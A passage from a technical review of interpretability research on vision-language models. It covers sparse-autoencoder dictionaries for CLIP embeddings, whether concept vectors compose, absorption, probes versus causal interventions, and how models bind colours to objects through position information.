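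Because most entries respond to only one modality, an entry for "red cube" may be useless for finding red cubes in pictures. Yet many of the entries' directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between image and text embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's cutoff. If pictures typically score 0.6 on an entry and captions 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 lets only pictures activate it, although the scores differ little. To find entries that correspond across modalities, they score each pair of entries by how strongly the two are active together on matching pictures and captions, multiplied by the cosine between the two entries. This links an entry for pictures of surfboards to several entries for related captions.

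Other researchers change the training so that both modalities use the same entries. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a penalty for each matching picture and caption,

Σ √(z_i² + w_i²),

where z_i and w_i are the strengths of entry i in the picture and the caption. If each uses a different entry with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both use the same entry, it is only 1.41. Together with random masking of entries, this produced more shared entries in CLIP. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a dictionary with separate entries for pictures and captions can always be turned into a better-aligned one, but their construction adds an entry for every picture-caption pair, so it says little about dictionaries of practical size. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found more shared entries with an autoencoder that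 selects them one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.

### Do the learned directions add up?

Even if a dictionary has good entries for white birds and small birds, their sum may not point to small white birds. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional if

v(small, white) = a · v(small) + b · v(white)

for some positive weights a and b. They tested this on CLIP embeddings of single CLEVR objects in three colours and three shapes, and of birds in three colours and three sizes. For each combination, they trained a linear model to detect it from the scores of the separate concepts. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 when every picture of the combination ranks above all the others, and the average cosine between the learned vectors and the means of labelled pictures:

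| Source of the vectors | Precision, CLEVR | Precision, birds | Cosine, CLEVR | Cosine, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| means of labelled pictures | 1.00 | .81 | | |
| principal component analysis | .98 | .66 | .58 | .50 |
| k-means clustering | .83 | .65 | .73 | .72 |
| dictionary learning | .89 | .65 | .75 | .66 |
| Stein and colleagues' method | 1.00 | .65 | .99 | .77 |
| random vectors | .57 | .45 | .06 | .04 |

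Compositional Concept Extraction looks for a subspace in which the embeddings form clear clusters, such as one cluster per colour. It uses the cluster centres as concept vectors, removes that subspace from the embeddings, and repeats the search for the next factor. Vectors for different factors are therefore always perpendicular, but vectors for values of the same factor may not be. The user has to choose the number of factors and the number of values per factor.

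On CLEVR, the method recovers the labelled means almost exactly. On birds, its vectors are closer to the labelled means than those of other methods, but they don't predict combinations any better. Stein and colleagues also measured how accurately weighted sums of the right vectors rebuild each embedding. Their method did best, with an average error of 0.459 on birds, but principal component analysis was close behind at 0.472. Random vectors had an error of 0.545.

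Stein and colleagues justify the right angles with a theorem that treats the vectors of composed concepts as independent random draws. Such vectors have no additive structure, yet their centred averages over colours and shapes are still nearly perpendicular, so right angles between averages are weak evidence that concepts compose. They also test only combinations with an ordinary additive meaning, though they mention "hot dog" as an exception and note that a sum can't distinguish a small car that is blue from a car that is "small blue".

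### When wholes replace parts

Training a sparse autoencoder can favour entries for whole combinations of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that if a colour and a shape often occur together, a single entry for "red triangle" keeps fewer entries active than separate ones for "red" and "triangle". Dictionary size also matters. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 entries if each colour and shape has its own, but 24 if each combination does. A dictionary with 11 entries is too small to cover every combination this way, but one with 24 can represent each picture with a single entry without learning "red" or "cube" separately.

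An entry for a general concept can also fail to activate on some examples of that concept, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular entries for "red" and "strawberry", and every strawberry in the data is red. A picture of a strawberry then needs both entries at strength 1, for a total of 2. A merged entry for "red strawberry" rebuilds the same embedding with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while "red" stays inactive. Absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse, as Shi and colleagues explain. A search for pictures where "red" and "strawberry" are both active would miss the strawberries, even though the combination is common.

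Splitting occurs when several narrower dictionary entries replace a general one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models these as entries that share a direction but are active on different inputs, such as one for red cars and another for red flowers. Their contributions still add up to the original entry's, so the reconstruction doesn't reveal the split.

Shi and colleagues review measurements of absorption in language models, where the task is to recognise the first letter of a word. Average absorption rates rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary, reaching about 0.35. Peng and colleagues found that general entries lost in medium-sized dictionaries can return in much larger ones, with 65,000 or 131,000 entries. They studied text embeddings, and their theory assumes that concepts can occur in any combination, which isn't true of colours on a single-coloured object.

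Adding an adjective can also change a noun's entries in ways that absorption doesn't fully explain. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, 20% to 60% of the entries active on the noun switched off. The trend was similar in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption. The entries for "yellow shovel" therefore may not include all those for "shovel", though an image encoder may behave differently from a language model.

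### Hierarchical dictionaries for CLIP

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general concepts alongside specific ones. In the version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the embedding on its own, then a larger part that includes it, and so on. Early entries can't leave gaps for later ones to fill, because some reconstructions don't include the later ones. In a small synthetic test, general entries stayed active alongside specific ones, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder they switched off.

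*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a dictionary of this kind on embeddings of animal and plant photographs. Entries at later levels tended to respond to more closely related species. This is encouraging for general and specific kinds, but composed concepts don't form a tree as species and families do, because "red cube" falls under both "red" and "cube" rather than a single parent.

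Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the number of active entries instead. During training, the autoencoder has to rebuild each embedding from only its strongest entry, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on. Rebuilding from one entry favors entries for whole combinations, since an entry for "red cube" is closer to the embedding of a red cube picture than an entry for "red" is. Reconstructions from more entries can also use entries for the parts.

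One of Zaigrajew and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP has 6,144 entries and reconstructs image embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.997. But a typical picture activates roughly 1,050 entries (about 17%), while the embedding itself has only 768 numbers. That is too many entries for a person to read through, and far from the sparsity that recovery theory assumes. The researchers could confirm names for only about 140 entries, including "smile" and "trio". They matched entries to a vocabulary of simple concepts, so an entry for an unusual combination would probably have remained unnamed. They suspect that stricter sparsity creates composite entries, because fewer of the strongly active entries had valid names in autoencoders with a fixed limit on active entries. This evidence is indirect, since an entry can lack a name for other reasons.

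A more direct remedy is to decide in advance which concept each dictionary entry stands for. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) does this for text-encoder embeddings used in image generation, by specifying which concepts are active in each training example. This keeps the parts of a composed concept separate, but it requires labels, and dictionaries were meant to remove that requirement.

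### A test on birds

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared dictionary entries with human labels on images. One of their datasets, CUB, labels birds with 312 attributes, many of them composed concepts such as "striped belly". They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 entries, on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and looked for the entries that best predicted each attribute.

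Groups of up to three entries matched the attributes better than single entries did, which suggests that dictionaries often spread an attribute over several entries. But even the groups did much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about these attributes that the entries don't isolate. The comparison favours the probes over the autoencoders because only the probes learn from the labels.

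Klotz and colleagues count a group of entries as active if any entry in it is active, which also limits what the test can find. This rule works if one entry responds to striped bellies on small birds and another to striped bellies on large birds. But if one responds to stripes and the other to bellies, as in an example they give, the group also responds to every plain belly. Detecting striped bellies would require both entries to be active, but a bird with striped wings and a plain belly could also activate both.

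Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted. Entries matched to "spotted" should switch on, and those matched to "solid" off. For one common type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionary had probably found entries that only correlate with the attributes. Another type of autoencoder showed no such drop on birds. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though they tested none as large as those in which Peng and colleagues found that general entries return.

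The edits provide better evidence than correlations, but they don't test binding. An entry for spots anywhere on the bird would also switch on when the breast becomes spotted, unless the bird already had spots elsewhere.

### What a list of entries leaves out

A list of active colours and shapes doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape. A red cube beside a blue sphere activates the same four entries as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Entries for whole objects would solve this. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of scenes are close to sums of object vectors, so such entries are possible in principle. But adding phrases such as "red cube" to SpLiCE's vocabulary probably wouldn't be enough, because comparing CLIP's image vectors with its text vectors hardly distinguishes a scene from the same scene with the colours swapped. This is true even though Koishigarina and colleagues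 could read the pairing from either kind of vector with linear probes.

A learned dictionary could use the information in the image embeddings directly. Sparsity would favour entries for whole objects, since two of them can replace four entries for colours and shapes. But these entries may improve reconstruction only slightly, because sums of value vectors can already explain much of the variation between scenes. An autoencoder with limited capacity may reduce its error more by learning other features, such as backgrounds.

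Decomposing each patch separately avoids some of the ambiguity. *CFM* (2026) trains a hierarchical dictionary of 8,192 entries on CLIP's spatial tokens, after cleaning them up with DINO. If "red" and "cube" are active on the same patches, they probably describe the same object, although patches that show two objects remain ambiguous.

None of these studies tests its dictionary on swapped scenes. A straightforward test would be to train an autoencoder on embeddings of two-object CLEVR scenes, then look for an entry that is active whenever there is a red cube and inactive when the scene has a blue cube and a red sphere instead. Leaving red cubes out of the training scenes would also show whether the dictionary can represent new combinations or only those it was trained on.

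## Do models use the directions that probes find?

A linear probe shows that an embedding contains some information, but the model may not use it. For example, probes can identify which colour belongs to which shape from CLIP's image embeddings, but the similarity scores CLIP computes between those embeddings and captions hardly reflect these pairings.

Here is an invented example. An embedding (y₁, y₂) is (1, 1) for red objects and (0, 0) for blue ones. The model answers "red" when y₁ is above 0.5 and ignores y₂. A probe that reads only y₂ is right about every picture. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher can change the embedding of a red object and see what happens to the answer:

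| Edit | Embedding | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | red | red |
| set y₂ to 0 | (1, 0) | blue | red |
| set y₁ to 0 | (0, 1) | red | blue |

Researchers call this an intervention. They can add a direction to an embedding, remove the embedding's component along it, or swap one direction for another. An edit can work even if the model uses only part of the direction. For example, setting both numbers to 0 also changes the answer to "blue", although y₂ contributes nothing.

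Most experiments of this kind use generative models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into spatial tokens and a small network converts them into vectors the same size as a language model's word vectors. The language model processes these vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer. Because there are many steps between the image vectors and the answer, results from these models may not apply to CLIP.

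### Turning a red square into a blue triangle

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. They used the image vectors that enter the language model in three generative models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3).

The main probe learns one vector u per combination. It compares u with every patch, gives more weight to patches that match, and classifies the weighted average using the same u. These probes were right at least 98% of the time on new pictures. The alternative is a centroid, such as the mean vector of patches from pictures of a red square minus the overall mean.

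Savietto and colleagues also constrained the probes. If each of the 36 probe vectors were the sum of one of six colour vectors and one of six shape vectors, together they would span at most ten dimensions after centring. The researchers therefore found the ten directions along which the probe vectors vary most and projected each vector onto them. This doesn't make the vectors exact sums, since vectors that aren't such sums can also lie in ten dimensions, but it removes much of what is peculiar to a single probe.

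To replace combination A with combination B, they changed every patch vector h to

h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B,

where v_A and v_B have length one. If A is a red square and B a blue triangle, the edit succeeds only if the model then denies seeing a red square, reports a blue triangle, and still reports a third object that was in the picture all along. The table shows how often this happened, in pictures that the model had described correctly without the edit:

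| Source of the vectors | Probe accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probe that weights patches | 98–100% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| the same, limited to ten dimensions | | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| probe that averages all patches equally | 73–89% | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| centroids | | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The most accurate probes gave the least useful directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, a probe with 88% accuracy produced a working direction in more than half of cases, while one with 99.9% accuracy never did.

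Savietto and colleagues explain that an unconstrained probe learns shortcuts that separate the training pictures but have little to do with how the model works. The size of the edit may also matter. The formula moves each patch by an amount proportional to h · v_A. If patches with a red square score 4 along the centroid but only 0.4 along the probe's vector, the probe's edit is about a tenth as large. An edit might therefore fail because it is too weak, even if its direction is right.

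The centroid results are good evidence that the answers depend on these vectors, because random damage to the picture's representation would rarely meet all three conditions. But the third object never shares a colour or shape with A or B, so it is the easiest kind to leave undisturbed. Suppose red, blue, square, triangle and circle are perpendicular vectors of length one, and each patch is the sum of its colour and its shape. The edit turns red + square into blue + triangle, as intended. It also turns a red circle into

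circle + ½ red + ½ blue − ½ square + ½ triangle,

which is no longer clearly red. The test pictures did contain objects that shared a feature with A, but the model was only asked about A, B and the third object.

The example also shows why edits can succeed without a special direction for red squares. Each patch has its own vector, so adding red and square in the same patch already links the two. One could test for such a direction by subtracting the average colour and shape vectors from the 36 centroids and editing with what remains.

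### From drawings to photographs

Savietto and colleagues also took vectors for six colours from drawings, with a single shade for each colour, and tested them on 60 photographs. An edit succeeded if the model named the new colour when asked about the object. Edits with centroids succeeded in 84.7% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 88.4% for InternVL2.5 and 95.7% for Gemma 3. Edits with the unconstrained probes succeeded in 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7%, respectively. The centroid results are impressive because the vectors came from flat drawings, while the photographs show real objects with shadows and many shades.

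Shapes transferred much less well. On photographs, centroids changed the reported shape in 19.7%, 1.1% and 25.8% of cases. For Qwen2.5-VL, success ranged from 86% when the original shape was a star to 1% when it was a square. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a drawing of a square differs too much from a real square object. They tested combinations only on drawings, so a vector for "red square" might well change the colour in a photograph but not the shape.

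### Overlapping vectors and mistakes

The 36 vectors are more similar for combinations that share a colour or shape than for combinations that share neither. Savietto and colleagues expected this similarity to cause mistakes when a model searches for, say, a purple heart among purple stars and blue hearts. They tested this on drawings with 2 to 40 distractors and recorded, for each drawing, the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any distractor's vector.

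Accuracy fell as this similarity rose. The correlations were −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and models could miss it, and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent and they could report it anyway. These correlations use averages over groups of pictures, which makes them stronger than they would be for single pictures. Because the similarity depends mainly on shared colours and shapes, the result may just mean that similar-looking objects are hard to tell apart. A causal test would have to change the similarity without changing the picture.

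A second task comes closer to separating the effect of the colour vectors from that of the colours in the images. The models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. Similarity between colour vectors correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how strongly a model preferred its answer, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model chose.

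In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a possible link between overlap and errors. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

### Taking the direction from the language model

Instead of training a probe and then checking whether the model uses its direction, one can derive the direction from the model's own computation. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, do this with a method they call DaP. They fix a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", and calculate how the language model's final vector changes when the object's image vectors change slightly. Averaged over a few pictures, these derivatives form a matrix J. The score for a word t is then

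z_t = w_t · J(v − v₀),

where v is the mean vector of the object's patches, v₀ is the average of v over the pictures used for J, and w_t is the vector that the language model uses to score t as its next word. Each word in the vocabulary thus gets a linear probe. To change yellow to pink, DaP moves the object's patches along

Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow).

Kim and colleagues used similar derivatives to test directions that they had found with a classifier. DaP gets the directions themselves from the derivatives.

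If any word is allowed as an answer, irrelevant words such as "taxi" can score highest when the question is about colour. For questions about attributes, de Senneville and colleagues therefore allow only the 200 words that are, on average, the model's most likely answers. Even then, DaP's top word matches the model's answer only about a third of the time, though the model's answer is among DaP's top five words more than half the time. J is therefore a rough approximation of what the language model does.

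They tested steering on photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, using Qwen3-VL-4B. An edit succeeded if the model's most likely answer became the target word. Every method moved the patches by the same distance, equal to the length of the object's mean patch vector, which is a large edit:

| Source of the direction | Pictures per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
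|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centroids | 256 | 39.8% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| trained probe | 256 | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| language model's input vectors for words | 0 | 6.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| DaP | 16 | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 43.8% |

When the edits were of equal length, trained probes beat centroids on everything except object names. This supports the suspicion that some of Savietto and colleagues' probes failed because their edits were too small, although the two studies also trained their probes differently.

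The gap between decoding and use is clearest for object names. A probe trained on 16 pictures per concept identified objects with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the model itself and 78.7% for DaP. But the probe's directions changed the model's answer only 9.7% of the time, and this fell to 5.0% when the probe was trained on 256 pictures.

DaP has a built-in advantage because it looks for the direction that changes the answer most. Such a direction could push the model towards saying "pink" without affecting anything else that depends on the object's colour. De Senneville and colleagues therefore reworded the question for the test. They also asked it in Chinese, where DaP's success rate was 83.0% for colours and 93.8% for materials, so its directions do more than favour an English word. Its success rate for object names fell to 11.7% in Chinese, but the other methods' rates fell too.

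Answers to indirect questions are further evidence that the model uses these directions. The model first cited a taxi's blur as a sign that it was moving, but after an edit removed "blurry" from the taxi, it described the car as stopped. These are selected examples, and de Senneville and colleagues note that the model may leave out some changes when they edit four attributes at once.

DaP also works, though less reliably, for values missing from the pictures used to calculate J. It succeeded in 25% of edits towards missing colours and 42% of edits towards missing materials. On four other models, it succeeded in 70% to 77% of edits towards colours included in the pictures, but only 9% to 23% of edits towards missing ones.

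### Side effects and missing controls

An edit meant to change one attribute should leave the others alone. To compare methods fairly, de Senneville and colleagues adjusted the strength of each until it succeeded 40% of the time. They then asked about unrelated things. For edits to individual attributes, these were the side effects:

| Source of the direction | Object's name changed | Unrelated yes-or-no answer changed |
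|---|---|---|
| centroids | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| trained probe | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| DaP | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The gap was smaller for colours, materials, shapes and activities. DaP changed the name in 8.7% of cases, and a probe trained on 16 times as many pictures did so in 10.9%. Stronger edits probably have more side effects, so these figures don't apply to the edits that succeeded over 80% of the time.

Both studies compare candidate directions with one another instead of with random directions of the same length. This hardly matters for colours, since an edit along a random direction is unlikely to produce one particular colour word. The language model's input vectors for words also serve as an informal control, because edits of equal length along them succeeded only 6.8% of the time. A random-direction control matters more for yes-or-no questions, where an edit could flip the answer just by disrupting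 the model. On these questions, DaP succeeded 89.5% of the time and trained probes 38.6%, but it is unknown how many of these answers any large edit would have flipped.

Models can also use information that linear probes miss. Qwen3-VL-4B recognised whether a person was "black haired" with 93.9% accuracy, while the best linear method, given 16 examples of each kind, reached 61.0%. De Senneville and colleagues suspect that averaging an object's patches dilutes information from the few that show hair. The same problem could affect probes for composed concepts, which often describe only part of an object.

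For open questions, DaP reads only the first token of an answer, so it can't distinguish "riding horse" from "riding bike". A yes-or-no question about the whole phrase avoids this problem. However, the pictures were crops around single objects, so even a successful edit for such a phrase would provide little evidence about binding.

### Binding by position

A generative model may not need a direction for "red cube" at all. It could find out where the cube is and then look up the colour at that place. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, found evidence for this in seven models. They showed a model two objects, such as an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and let it complete "There is an orange triangle and a". They identified three groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens:

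1. The first group finds the position of the orange triangle.
2. The second selects the position of the object that the sentence hasn't mentioned.
3. The third retrieves the colour and shape from the patches at that position.

Assouel and colleagues call the vectors that pass between these stages position IDs. In most of the models, a position ID represents an object's place relative to the other objects, whatever the object's colour or shape.

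To test the account, they averaged the heads' outputs separately for the left and right positions, then added the difference between the two averages to make the model switch objects. In realistic renderings of two coloured animals, this edit made every model give the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, for every group of heads. These success rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of many settings for the strength of the edit and the number of heads.

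The intervention is still linear, but its direction represents "left" or "right". The intervention can change the reported colour because each patch has its own vector, which encodes colour, shape and position together.

Other tests assess specificity by comparing changes to different layers or heads. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an earlier version of the study, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) swapped the position information of two objects in the layers where the third group of heads operates. The model then reported the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, and far less often when they made the swap in earlier layers or in all layers. In the 2026 version, switching off the 250 highest-ranked of 2,560 heads reduced one model's counting accuracy to zero, while switching off the 500 lowest-ranked left it near 70%. The lowest-ranked heads are a limited control because they may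 do little for any task.

When objects shared colours and shapes, their position IDs were less distinct and models made more binding errors. Assouel and colleagues replaced these IDs with clean ones from scenes where the objects differed more. Accuracy rose by 4.6 to 11.1 percentage points, closing between a tenth and a half of the gap between the two kinds of scene. Some improvement was to be expected, since a clean ID gives the model the object's position. Either the remaining errors have other causes or the replacement IDs were imperfect.

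Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, show that a model can represent a position before it represents a colour. They gave Qwen2-VL two pictures, each of three coloured squares. The correct answer was the first square, which was red, in the first picture and the third square, which was black, in the second. They copied the vector at the last word of the question from the second run into the first. In layers 20 to 22, this made the model answer "blue", the colour of the third square in the first picture, so the copied vector encoded "third" rather than "black". Copying it produced "black" only from layer 23 on.

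Cui and colleagues also found that most of this position information comes from the image encoder and extends beyond the objects into background patches. Amplifying it in all patches corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in COCO photographs.

Training can make a model use positions more explicitly. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo, which lists the coordinates of objects before counting them. As it writes each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrates on that object, and replacing this attention pattern with the one for another object makes the model more likely to write that other object's coordinates. When they trained other models to point this way, binding errors disappeared on their counting and search tasks.
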